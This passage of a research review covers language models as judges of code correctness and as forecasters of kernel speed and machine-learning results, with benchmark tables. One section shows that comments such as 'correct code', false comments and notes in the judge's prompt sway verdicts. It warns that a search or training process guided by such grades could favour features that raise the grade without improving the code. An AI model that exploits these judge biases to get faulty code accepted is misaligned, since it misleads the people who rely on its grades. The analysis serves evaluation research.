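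On Java, GPT-4-turbo accepted 50% of the wrong functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. Most of the functions were wrong, and the published rates imply that about half of those it accepted were wrong. On Python, it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the test results on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. Changing the prompt made little difference. The Java kappa was 0.17 when the prompt asked for a rationale and 0.16 when it did not.

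Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how the wrong programs were produced. Jin and Chen mostly used working solutions with a bug put in, while Crupi and colleagues used failed attempts by language models, which tend to look like a sensible answer to the task. A further test by Crupi and colleagues supports this explanation. They took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted, and used a mutation tool to insert a random bug into each. Each judge rejected at least 88% of the altered functions. GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python, although it had accepted 35% of the wrong Python functions written by language models.

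Some of that success came about because the models tended to reject altered code even when it was still correct. The researchers also rewrote each of the 332 functions without changing what it did, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones, though it had accepted all the originals. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half.

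The researchers examined 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections from each of the eight models to find out why the judges erred. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge missed a bug, such as the lack of a check for null values that the description asked for. In 32% it lacked knowledge of the surrounding project, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. In a third of the false rejections, the judge hallucinated, either criticising statements that weren't in the function or reporting that a feature was missing when it was there. In another 19% it misunderstood what a statement did. A few of the rejections were correct, because the program was wrong and the tests had missed it.

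Subtle bugs also misled the judge in *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,800 code-completion tasks in six languages. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave each completion a score from 0 to 10 for relevance and helpfulness. Three people scored 450 of the same completions. The judge mostly ranked them as people did (rank correlation 0.81), but in 50 cases the two scores differed by more than 2 points.

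The judge was too generous in 31 of those 50 cases. In 19 of them, the code looked plausible but had a small logical error, such as a loop that ran one step too far or a reference to the wrong variable. In the other 12, the completion included unrequested code, which the judge counted as helpful and the people counted as a fault. The judge was too harsh in the remaining 19 cases, of which 13 involved short but accurate documentation that left out optional tags and six involved unusual code that worked. This is only weak evidence that the judge tends to be lenient, because a judge equally likely to err in either direction would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight.

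Kumarappan and colleagues' rubric does not cover correctness, and the scores tracked test results poorly. Mistral Medium 3.5 had the highest average score, 9.22, and passed 32.1% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 scored 6.11 and passed 43.5%. A technical fault may explain some of this mismatch. In C#, none of Mistral's completions passed and their measured similarity to the reference solutions was zero, yet the judge gave them 9.26 on average. It is hard to see how a judge could rate such completions as so relevant unless the tests and the judge received different text.

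### Does it matter who wrote the code?

Crupi and colleagues also compared how judges rated code written by models and by people. For each judge, they took the share of functions it accepted and subtracted the share that passed the tests. For GPT-4-turbo on Java, the difference was between +0.19 and +0.41 for code from each of the eight models, and −0.47 for code written by people. All eight judges underrated the human-written functions. The researchers suggest that human code may look less natural to a language model.

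Part of this contrast comes from the measure. The researchers had kept only human-written functions that passed the tests, so a judge could underrate them but never overrate them. About 68% of the model-written Java functions were wrong, going by the published rates, which gave the judge many chances to overrate. Suppose a judge ignored authorship and always accepted 50% of wrong functions and rejected 28% of correct ones. Its score would be −0.28 for the human-written functions, and for the model-written ones it would be

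0.50 × 0.68 − 0.28 × 0.32 = +0.25

Comparing only correct functions avoids this problem. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the correct human-written functions, and the published rates imply that it rejected about 19% of the correct model-written ones. The gap is still large, but authorship may not be the cause. The human-written functions cover all 184 Java tasks, including those that the models usually failed, while the correct model-written functions come mainly from tasks that were easy for models to solve, which may also be easier to judge.

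### Harder tasks and vaguer descriptions

*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, compared using a language model as a judge, which predicts directly whether a program is correct, with using one to write unit tests (small checks of a program's output) to run against the program. Both methods did worse on harder problems. Combining them consistently beat using either alone, though running the tests reduces the savings from using a judge.

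With the shortest prompt, all five of Jin and Chen's judges rejected more correct programs on MBPP than on HumanEval, even though MBPP solutions are shorter, averaging 6.8 lines against 11.5 by Kumarappan and colleagues' count. A likely reason is that MBPP usually describes a task in a single sentence, so the judge fills in missing details and then rejects programs that don't match them. Missing code context seems to matter less, since Crupi and colleagues' judges did no better when the 2025 analysis was repeated using only functions without outside dependencies.

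Some mistakes are hard to see in a program's text. *Delulu* (2026) gave four judges pairs of code completions, one valid and one containing something invented, such as a package that doesn't exist. The best judge, GPT-5.2-Codex, judged both completions correctly in 56% to 90% of pairs, depending on the kind of invention. Invented imports were the hardest for every judge, since recognising one requires knowing which packages exist. The labels came from a language model and had not yet been checked by running the code, so some apparent errors may be correct verdicts.

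### Small judges trained for the task

A small model trained to judge code can match a much larger one without this training, at least on tasks similar to those in its training data. Crupi and colleagues had five small models write Java solutions to 722 tasks and ran the solutions on tests. They trained four judges on 19,484 of the results, then evaluated them on 5,641 solutions to 145 other tasks. Training raised the kappa of Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, which has 3 billion parameters, from 0.35 to 0.57. GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 commercial model that they estimate has about 80 billion parameters, scored 0.54 without this training. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, rose from 0 to 0.45.

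Training made all four judges stricter. Llama 3.2 3B went from accepting 48% of the wrong programs to accepting 8%, and Gemma 3 4B went from 78% to 15%, but all four judges also rejected more correct programs. The training data probably contributed to this, because about 70% of its solutions were wrong.

The test set had the same proportion of wrong solutions, so it also favoured strict judges. The trained Qwen judge accepted about 13% of the wrong programs, and its kappa implies that it rejected roughly 29% of the correct ones. GPT-4.1-mini accepted 23% of the wrong programs and rejected 16% of the correct ones. The two would be about equally accurate on an even mix of correct and wrong programs, and GPT-4.1-mini would be more accurate if most programs were correct.

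These judges still missed substantial errors. Two of the researchers examined 223 wrong programs that the trained Qwen judge had accepted and found a mistake in the algorithm in 60% of them. But the judges were useful for selection. When one to three of them chose among several candidates from a small generator, the result beat a single attempt by the largest model in the generator's family in four of five cases.

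Both sets of tasks came from the same benchmarks, and the same five models wrote all the solutions, so the judges may do worse on programs by other models. *Aletheia* provides a way to test this, using programs from different sources that are run to determine their labels. In its reinforcement learning experiments, small judges gained most from on-policy training, in which a judge learns from verdicts it has just produced. For larger judges, training to reason before giving a verdict mattered more.

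### Are judges lenient or severe?

*Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports in its review that earlier studies often found small and open models too lenient. Yet Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest judge in Jin and Chen's study, was the most severe. In one study, GPT-4-turbo tended to be lenient in Java and severe in Python, even with the same prompt. Models do seem to have different tendencies, but the same judge can err in either direction.

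Judges' self-contradictions are one sign of such tendencies. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o look for explanations that disagreed with the verdict they accompanied. Of GPT-4o's own contradictions, 93% were rejections with an explanation that favoured the program, whereas 88% of Gemini's were acceptances with an explanation that described a fault in it. Two models can thus reach similar findings about a program but give opposite verdicts.

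Models from 2026 differ in the same way. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested them on definitions instead of code. Most rejected more than half of the correct definitions. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 74.6% of them, but also many false ones. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged formal specifications, which state in mathematical form what a program must do. It wrongly accepted 49 of 191 faulty specifications (26%) and wrongly rejected 26 of 336 good ones (8%). It was therefore lenient, but it was judging specifications it had written itself, and it also saw a few test cases.

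For code itself, the most recent figures come from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which includes models released as late as September 2026. A Youden's J of 0 means that the judge accepts correct and wrong programs equally often:

| Judge | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | Youden's J | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 9.7% |
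| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |

The Claude models and Kimi accept nearly everything, while GPT-6 Astra rejects more than half of both the correct and the wrong programs. If GPT-6 Astra's verdicts on the two programs in a pair were independent, it would accept the correct one and reject the wrong one in about 25% of pairs (0.416 × 0.596). It does so in only 8.6%, so it must usually give both programs the same verdict, presumably because its verdicts depend on something the programs share, such as the task.

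These models are capable, yet their results are close to guessing, which suggests that the wrong programs in this set are unusually hard to spot. The rates are probably a poor guide to everyday code. They may instead show that a judge gives a default answer when it can't find the evidence it needs, and that the default differs between models. On short exercises with inserted bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected far too many correct programs and accepted few wrong ones, the reverse of the newer Claude models here. The change could come from the model, the prompt or the kind of mistake, and no study has yet varied all three on the same set of tasks.

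## Which irrelevant features sway a judge of code?

A correctness judge should give the same verdict to any two programs that behave identically. Researchers test this by changing something irrelevant to the right answer, such as a comment, a variable name or a sentence in the judge's prompt, and counting the verdicts that change. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, an experiment on the forum LessWrong, uses a very simple version of this test. A model reviews a Python snippet and answers MERGE or TEST, and only the tag naming the coding agent that supposedly wrote the snippet varies.

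Many judges generate text partly at random, so some of their verdicts change even when the input doesn't. In *Bias in the Loop*, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compared the same pairs of programs twice under the same prompt and gave different verdicts on 16% of the code-generation pairs. Random changes go in both directions, so a consistent shift towards one verdict is evidence of bias.

### Comments, names and unused functions

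Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested surface changes on 2,000 programs that people had submitted to beginners' programming contests on AtCoder, with 200 correct and 200 wrong programs in each of five languages. The researchers removed all the comments, then made six altered versions of each program, all of which behaved exactly like the original. The judges had to reason about the code before giving a verdict.

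The table shows the results for four judges on the Python programs. The first number in each cell is for correct programs and the second is for wrong ones. The top row gives the percentage of unmodified programs accepted, and the other rows give the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
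| None (share accepted) | 84.7 / 36.9 | 79.7 / 36.5 | 64.2 / 19.3 | 49.0 / 16.5 |
| Comment "correct code" | +7.5 / +12.1 | +8.4 / +11.7 | +18.6 / +15.4 | +34.3 / +25.4 |
| Comment that an expert wrote it | −0.1 / +2.3 | +1.6 / +3.3 | −1.0 / −0.6 | −2.8 / 0.0 |
| Comment that a beginner wrote it | −5.1 / −7.9 | −3.7 / −4.3 | −11.0 / −6.1 | +0.5 / −1.4 |
| False comments about what the code does | −24.2 / −19.4 | −10.9 / −13.0 | −15.5 / −4.8 | −24.5 / −9.5 |
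| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | +2.6 / +7.7 | +4.6 / +11.7 | +8.8 / +11.7 | +1.0 / +1.6 |
| One unused function added | −7.0 / −4.1 | +1.9 / +6.7 | −3.5 / +0.5 | −4.6 / +0.7 |

Each number is based on only 200 programs, so shifts of two or three points could be chance. The larger shifts are consistent. The comment "correct code" made all eight judges in the study more lenient, and the average effect of the six changes was between 7.4 and 8.0 points in every language.

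Overall accuracy can hide these shifts. Adding the "correct code" comment changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdict on at least 17% of the Python programs. Yet its accuracy on the even mix of correct and wrong programs rose from 72.5% to 74.1%, because it had been too strict and the comment made it more lenient.

The comments about an expert had surprisingly little effect, given that they also stated that the code was right. The shorter comment may work better because it repeats the word that the judge must choose, "correct" or "incorrect".

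False comments did the most to make judges reject code. An AI model wrote two or three for each program, using terms from the task but describing the code wrongly. In Java, they cut GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. In one example, the judge used the false description to justify its rejection. Moon and colleagues note that GPT-4o was more vulnerable to these comments than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. But Llama accepted only 12% of correct Python programs without the comments and 2% with them, so its acceptance rate had little room to fall.

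Random variable names usually made judges more lenient. In a further test with Gemini on Python, one-letter names made it slightly stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Moon and colleagues suggest that long names look sophisticated to a model. A simpler explanation is that meaningless names make a fault harder to find. One of their examples fits this explanation better, because the judge's reasoning about the renamed program was wrong. In the examples with flattering comments, the reasoning was sound and only the verdict was wrong.

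Crupi and colleagues found the opposite tendency: judges rejected many functions that were still correct after a harmless rewrite. But the study began with functions that the judges had accepted, so a verdict could only change to a rejection.

Adding one unused function to a program had no consistent effect, but adding several did. With eight added to each Python program, Gemini accepted 89.3% of the correct programs, up from 79.7%, and 53.4% of the wrong ones, up from 36.5%. The cause could be length, since the additions made the programs more than five times as long, but it could also be apparent complexity or the fact that the unused functions came from correct solutions to other problems.

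Asking the judge to write tests before giving a verdict reduced its bias but also made it less accurate. Gemini wrote at least three test cases from the task description, then worked through the code on each one without running it. The average shift fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points for correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 for wrong ones. False comments lost most of their effect, but "correct code" still raised the acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points. On unaltered programs, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. The ordinary prompt was also more accurate under each of the six changes, so it would have been the better choice for a developer who wanted correct verdicts, despite its greater bias.

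All of these judges are now old. The newest, Gemini 2.0 Flash, came out in early 2025, and Moon and colleagues first posted the study that May. The size of the shifts in current models is unknown.

### Notes in the judge's prompt

*Bias in the Loop* changes the prompt and keeps the code fixed. Its 5,352 comparisons come from Jiang and colleagues' CodeJudgeBench, and each pairs a right answer with a wrong one. The judge chooses between two solutions to a problem (code generation, 2,103 pairs), two attempts to fix a faulty program (repair, 2,409), or two unit tests, one of which expects the wrong output (test generation, 840).

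The prompt included a note about the two answers, for example that the first was a refined revision and the second the original draft. The note always described the first answer as the refined, authoritative or confident one, and the researchers ran each comparison twice, once with the correct answer first and once with it second. If the note makes the judge more careful, accuracy should rise in both orders. If it only makes the judge favour the first answer, accuracy should rise when that answer is correct and fall when it is wrong.

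The table shows the accuracy of two small judges, in per cent. Each cell gives accuracy with the right answer placed first, then with it placed second.

| Note about the first answer | Qwen3-4B: generation | Qwen3-4B: repair | Qwen3-4B: tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: generation | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: repair | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 / 75.4 | 74.4 / 79.8 | 58.4 / 71.1 | 61.0 / 44.3 | 67.4 / 49.3 | 62.4 / 38.0 |
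| Follows an expert handbook | 71.7 / 71.7 | 79.2 / 73.4 | 50.3 / 67.7 | 78.1 / 23.9 | 82.8 / 26.5 | 81.9 / 20.2 |
| Refined revision | 76.7 / 65.5 | 84.0 / 67.5 | 57.8 / 69.8 | 86.9 / 16.8 | 87.7 / 20.0 | 88.1 / 13.4 |
| Confident tone | 76.4 / 66.9 | 83.6 / 73.8 | 65.3 / 60.4 | 92.6 / 8.4 | 93.0 / 12.7 | 87.9 / 12.2 |
| Long and detailed | 57.6 / 80.2 | 69.2 / 81.3 | 42.7 / 79.7 | 30.4 / 72.1 | 51.2 / 61.7 | 25.4 / 74.6 |

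The position of the right answer alone affects how well a judge does. Without any note, Qwen3-4B did better when the right answer came second, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did better when it came first. Jiang and colleagues also found judges sensitive to answer order, variable names and misleading comments.

In most cases, the notes about authority, refinement and tone raised accuracy when they favoured the right answer and lowered it when they favoured the wrong one. The note about length worked the other way and pushed both judges towards the second answer. It called that answer concise and to the point, which a judge could easily read as praise. The code itself had not been made longer, so the result does not necessarily contradict the usual preference for longer answers.

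The largest effect was on a judge with almost no ability. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was right on 52.6% of the code-generation pairs, averaged over both orders, against 50% for guessing. With the note about a confident tone, it chose the first answer about 92% of the time, whichever answer was right. Qwen3-4B, which averaged 71.5%, moved by only about 9 points in each direction under the same note. However, it gave a usable verdict in only 44% of all comparisons, and the accuracies exclude the rest.

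The notes mattered most on hard problems, where the judge could tell less from the code itself. On easy repairs, the note about refinement changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 3 points when the right answer came first and 2 when it came second. On hard repairs, the note raised accuracy from 43.0% to 61.6% when the right answer came first and lowered it from 54.5% to 36.7% when it came second.

Asking the same question twice doesn't expose this kind of bias. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict on 58.6% of repeated code-generation pairs without a note, and on 86.1% with the note about tone. A judge that ignored the code and picked the first answer at random 92% of the time would give the same verdict on 85%. Swapping the order of the answers exposes the bias, because the judge then favours a different program.

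*Bias in the Loop* also reports results for a GPT model, but they can't count as separate evidence. The GPT model's changes in accuracy match Qwen3-4B's to two decimal places in all 33 combinations of note and task, which would not happen if the researchers had measured two different models. The paper also reports GPT's accuracy only with the right answer first, so even if the figures were correct, readers could not tell better judgement from a preference for the first answer.

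### Small changes that do matter

A judge can also miss a change that breaks the program. Fedrushkov, He and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic vs. Structural Signals*, compared two ways of grading code on HumanEval-X, a multilingual version of the HumanEval exercises. One was an explicit judge, a model asked to give the solution a quality score. The other was *log-probability scoring*, in which nobody asks the model for an opinion. The model reads the task and then the code, and the score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn:

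score = Σ log P(token | task and earlier tokens)

The explicit judges, especially the larger ones, did well on model-written programs but failed to tell correct solutions from copies with one minimal mutation, such as a changed operator. Log-probability scoring did worse on the model-written programs but consistently scored the original solution above its mutated copy.

The formula suggests why. Suppose the model gives an operator in the original a probability of 0.9 and its replacement in the mutated copy a probability of 0.02. If the other tokens keep about the same probabilities, the copy scores ln(0.9 / 0.02) = 3.8 lower. Two independently written programs differ in many tokens, most of them irrelevant to correctness. If one has 100 tokens and the other 140, each with a probability of 0.9, the longer one scores 4.2 lower because of its length alone. Dividing by the number of tokens would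 remove that difference, but unusual names or an unusual approach would still lower the score of a correct program.

Familiarity could also explain part of the success with mutations. The HumanEval solutions have been public since 2021, so a model may give the original a high probability because it saw that text in training, without detecting any fault in the mutated copy. Testing with correct rewrites of the same solutions would help separate the two explanations.

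The failure of the explicit judges is hard to reconcile with Jin and Chen's results, in which most judges rejected over 90% of the HumanEval programs with inserted bugs. The form of the question may matter, because a yes-or-no question makes the judge decide whether there is a fault, while a judge scoring quality can give a good program and a nearly identical broken one the same score.

Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Blind Spots*, found that even judges already in production missed errors critical to the domain when they assessed generated COBOL.

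Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on what the grade is for. Clear names don't make a program correct, but a developer who has to maintain it will care about them. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* tested 13 judge models on developers' preferences. It found that people and models systematically differ in the criteria they weigh most, so a judge can be wrong about style as well as correctness.

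### Why optimisation makes these faults worse

A comment claiming that the code is correct does the most harm when only some programs have it. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 12.0% of the correct Python programs without a comment, but 28.2% of the wrong ones with the comment "correct code" at the top. Using its verdicts to choose between a correct program without the comment and a wrong one with it would favour the wrong one.

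Moon and colleagues' figures also allow a rough comparison between the effects of correctness and the two-word comment on acceptance. GPT-4o's acceptance rate was 47.8 percentage points higher for correct Python programs than for wrong ones, while the comment raised the rate for wrong programs by 12.1 points. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 32.5 points and the comment added 25.4, more than three-quarters as much.

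A search or training process guided by a judge's grades can favour any feature that raises the grade without improving the program, including features no researcher has thought to test. It also can't learn to avoid a small bug that doesn't lower the grade. People could exploit a judge's known biases to get bad code accepted.

Developers can remove some of the known influences before grading. Deleting comments would eliminate four of Moon and colleagues' six changes, and giving variables standard names would eliminate a fifth. When a judge compares two programs, developers can present them in both orders and average the results. They can also keep each program's history out of the prompt. In a search that repeatedly compares a revised program with its predecessor, a judge told which one is the revision could favour it even when the change made the program worse.

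## How well can a model predict a program's speed or score?

A correct kernel can still be slow, and a machine-learning program that runs without error can still produce a poor model, so predicting speed or score takes more than finding bugs. Models that have learned from real runs of similar programs predict these results much better than models that only reason about the code, but they become less accurate when the programs or tasks are new.

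### Kernel speed in eight bins

Khan and colleagues sort speedups over the reference kernel into eight bins:

| Bin | Speedup | Value used in averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 0.25 | mean of the examples in the bin |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.71 to 1 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 1 to 1.41 | 1.19 |
| 6 | 1.41 to 2 | 1.68 |
| 7 | 2 to 4 | 2.83 |
| 8 | above 4 | mean of the examples in the bin |

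The bins are coarse because a model reading source code can hardly distinguish a speedup of 2 from one of 3. The model gives each kernel eight probabilities, which combine into an expected speedup. A kernel with a 60% probability for bin 5 and 40% for bin 7 has an expected speedup of 0.6 × 1.19 + 0.4 × 2.83 = 1.85. It ranks above a kernel with a 100% probability for bin 6 (1.68), even though its most likely bin, 5, is lower.

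The test set has 480 Triton kernels for six tasks from a public kernel-writing competition, with ten kernels in each bin for each task. Gemini models wrote the kernels, and Khan and colleagues timed them on Nvidia A100 GPUs. Every kernel works, so the test doesn't cover kernels that crash or compute the wrong answer.

The main measure, *speedup recovered*, simulates a search that can time only some of its candidates. It is the highest measured speedup among the kernels with the highest expected speedups, divided by the highest measured speedup in the whole set. If the best kernel overall reaches 5 and the best in the selected group reaches 4, the forecaster has recovered 80%. The published figure is the average over selections of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the kernels. *Forecast error* is the average absolute difference between the predicted bin's value and the measured speedup.

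| Forecaster | Speedup recovered | ECE | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | 93.1% | 0.624 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.9% | 0.479 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.9% | 0.441 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 79.9% | 0.401 | 0.81 |

The order by ECE is exactly the reverse of the order by speedup recovered. ECE here compares the model's confidence with how often it names the exact bin. If Gemini's gap of 62 points is all overconfidence, it named the right bin at most 38% of the time. It could still rank kernels well, since a forecast one bin too high does little harm when the other forecasts are too high as well. (Gemini may also have had an advantage in forecasting kernels written by Gemini models.)

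Even a random ranking would do well at the larger budgets, because ten of each task's 80 kernels are more than four times as fast as the reference, and a random quarter of the 80 would include at least one of those about 95% of the time. The smaller budgets are a better test of the ranking. GPT-OSS-20B recovered 77% of the best speedup from the top 5% of its list, and roughly 70% from the top 1%.

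GPT-OSS-20B's forecasts for two kernels written for the same task were well reasoned in one case and rested on a false assumption in the other. The first kernel moved most of the computation to 16-bit numbers. The model correctly predicted that the central multiplication would gain little, because the reference already used a 16-bit format there, and that the gain would come from the surrounding steps. It predicted a speedup of 1.3, and the measured speedup was 1.71. Khan and colleagues count this as the right bin, though by their own table 1.71 belongs one bin higher. The second kernel replaced `einsum`, a PyTorch function for multiplying arrays, with a direct matrix multiplication. The model put this kernel in bin 8 on the assumption that `einsum` was slow, but both versions call the same library routine, and the measured speedup was 1.02, three bins lower.

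Khan and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning on kernels from the same six tasks. The best of the three rewards they tried gave a point for the right bin plus a Brier term for the whole forecast. Training with it lowered ECE by 0.106 but slightly increased forecast error, by 0.13. Speedup recovered rose by 2.1 points, but repeated runs of the untrained model varied by 3.9 points, so only the improvement in calibration is clear.

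They then used this trained forecaster in a real search, with Gemini-3 Flash writing the kernels. The ordinary search timed every new kernel. The other search generated four times as many and timed only the quarter that the forecaster ranked highest, so both used the same number of GPU measurements. The forecaster's search found a faster kernel on three of the six tasks and did about equally well on a fourth. The ordinary search won on the other two, by about 5% and 7%. The searches on those two tasks had come close to their final results within the first few steps, so a forecaster could add little. Three wins in six is a weaker result than the abstract's claim that the forecaster leads to faster kernels. The budgets were also equal only in GPU measurements, since the forecaster's search had to generate four times as many kernels and make the forecasts too.

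A search mostly involves judging small revisions, which is harder than ranking kernels spread evenly from very slow to very fast. Khan and colleagues collected 1,347 pairs of a kernel and its revision, and tested how well forecasters could predict which revisions were at least 1.25 times as fast as the original. Only 9% of revisions were that fast, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.09. The best forecaster scored 0.20. For revisions at least twice as fast, which made up 3% of the pairs, it scored 0.31. The forecasts are better than chance, but most of the revisions they flag would be false alarms.

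### Memory and latency as plain numbers

A much smaller model can predict numbers directly if it is trained on enough examples. In *Regression Language Models for Code*, Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a model of about 300 million parameters on programs paired with measurements. They took the part that reads the code from an existing language model, kept it fixed, and trained only the part that writes the number. The model writes a sign, a power of ten and then the digits, so 72.5 becomes plus, 10⁻¹, 7, 2, 5. This format handles a few bytes and several gigabytes equally well, so the data doesn't need rescaling.

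Akhauri and colleagues trained a single model to predict several measures, including the peak memory of Python programs, the run time of Triton kernels and the accuracy of neural networks. They mostly report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when predicted and measured values put the programs in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.9 for the memory use of solutions to APPS exercises. In one example, the model predicted 5,488 bytes for a solution that used 5,464, and 10,490 bytes for a solution to the same exercise that used 9,672. The correlation pools many exercises, though, so part of it may come from recognising which exercises need a lot of memory.

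The correlation was lower on CodeNet, a large collection of contest submissions, ranging from 0.75 for C++ down to 0.35 for PHP. The model wasn't given the problem statement or the program's input, but it could make up for this because the training and test submissions answer the same questions, so its training data included the memory use of other solutions to each one. Akhauri and colleagues say that this data therefore can't test prediction on a new question.

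For neural networks, the measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The model's average tau across five well-known collections of network designs was 0.46, which means it put about 73% of pairs in the right order if there were no ties. This was the highest average among the methods compared, including networks built specially to read graphs.

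GPT-5, prompted with up to about 50 solved examples, did worse than the small trained model on all four datasets tested. With no examples, its predictions of memory use on APPS were negatively correlated with actual memory use. Each query with 50 examples cost about $0.31, which is enough to rent a GPU for roughly an hour. The small model can answer 45,000 queries in that time.

### What an experiment will print

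Ko and colleagues' predictor, MLE-World, reads the program, the list of installed packages with their versions, a summary of the data files, and the time limit. It then predicts the type of exception (one of 82 classes, including "none"), the terminal output, the validation score, and whether the program will write a submission file. The package versions matter because the same line of code can work in one version of a library and crash in another.

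Ko and colleagues ran AIDE, the tree-search agent, with five different language models on 17 machine-learning competitions and kept 497,056 of the resulting programs for training. Just over half had crashed and another 7% had run out of time. They kept these failures because an agent's drafts often fail, and a predictor trained only on successes would be weakest on failing drafts.

The test of MLE-World used 1,700 other programs, 100 per competition. A language model judged whether the predicted and real terminal outputs matched, and it agreed with human labels on 96.7% of a separate sample. A predicted validation score counted as correct if it was within 5% of the real one.

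| Method | Terminal output | Exception type | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-World | 77.9% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 41.1% | 57.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, prompted | 17.8% | 27.5% | 16.3% |
| Copy the most similar training program's result | 28.0% | 41.1% | 55.6% |
| Give the task's usual result | – | 34.2% | 55.2% |

MLE-World's training and test programs come from the same 17 competitions, while the prompted models had seen no results from any of them. This advantage matters most for the validation score. Predicting the competition's median score without looking at the program was right 55.2% of the time, so a large part of MLE-World's lead over DeepSeek here comes from knowing which scores are usual. The terminal output is better evidence that MLE-World learned something about programs, because a small difference in the code can cause a completely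 different error, and copying the output of the most similar program matched only 28% of the time.

MLE-World recognised every syntax error in the test set, but only 62% of the programs that ran out of time. Syntax errors are visible in the code, but run time depends on how model size, amount of data and number of training rounds combine, which the predictor has to estimate for hardware it can't observe.

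Ko and colleagues also tested MLE-World on three competitions that were absent from training. It matched the terminal output of 53.3% of the programs, 25 percentage points fewer than on familiar competitions but more than DeepSeek's 42.1%. DeepSeek was slightly better at predicting the type of exception, with 63.7% against 60.3%. Most of these 300 programs failed, so the result mainly concerns errors in loading files and using libraries, which are similar across competitions, and provides little evidence about how well the model can forecast scores on a new one.

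### Choosing the better of two programs

An agent deciding which program to keep needs to know only which one is better. Zheng and colleagues built their set of 18,438 comparisons from 895 programs that two agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks. They paired programs for the same task, dropped pairs with nearly equal results, and balanced whether the better program came first or second. They included only programs that ran successfully, so the set excludes crashes, the most common problem with agents' programs.

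The models also received a report on the data. GPT-5.1 wrote a script to summarise each dataset, a person checked that the script had run properly, and GPT-5.1 turned the script's output into advice. One piece of advice was that accuracy would be a misleading metric because only 8.5% of the examples were positive. Preparing the report requires running code once per task, rather than once per program.

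DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program in 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 in 58.8%, compared with 50.8% for always choosing the more complex program. In a separate analysis of the full set, DeepSeek reached 56.7% from the task and code alone, 59.0% with the raw statistics added and 61.3% with the written report. With a report on the wrong dataset it scored 56.8%, so the gain came from the facts about the data, not the longer prompt. Reasoning helped about as much, raising DeepSeek's score on a smaller set of pairs from 55.9% to 61.3%. Among Qwen models from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, accuracy levelled off at around 30 billion.

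The models did worse when ranking more than two programs. They put the best one first in 31.1% of lists, and the rank correlation was about 0.23. Some of that drop is unavoidable because guessing also gets harder as a list grows, but a correlation of 0.23 is low.

Lee and colleagues did much better by training on results from the same corpus. They built their selector, ForeCritic, from Kev-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model designed to choose between given options. ForeCritic reads the task, the data report and both programs, then gives a probability to each of the two answers without writing any text. They trained it for 4.2 hours on eight GPUs, using 5,000 pairs labelled by which program had scored higher on the test data.

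On 12,438 other pairs, ForeCritic picked the better program 79.4% of the time. Kev-9B, before this training, was right on 54.5%. It was also badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.89 and an ECE of 0.345, compared with 0.025 for ForeCritic. ForeCritic's probabilities also help identify its more reliable choices. It gave its choice a probability above 0.9 in 38% of pairs, and it was right on 95% of those.

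ForeCritic's 79.4% accuracy overstates how well it would do on new programs, because the test pairs often contain programs from the training set. The 5,000 training pairs use at most 895 programs, so each program appears at least 11 times on average. A model can learn that a particular program usually wins and use this to judge a pair it has never seen. The published figures imply an accuracy of about 81.5% when both programs had appeared in training and 77.7% when only one had. Accuracy was 71.5% on the 501 pairs where neither had.

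Lee and colleagues conclude that those 501 pairs are harder, since Kev-9B also did worse on them, at 48.1%. That may be part of the reason, but a model that scores so close to chance is a poor measure of difficulty. In any case, 71.5% is the better estimate for an agent writing new programs on a familiar task, and it is still well above what the prompted models achieved on the full corpus.

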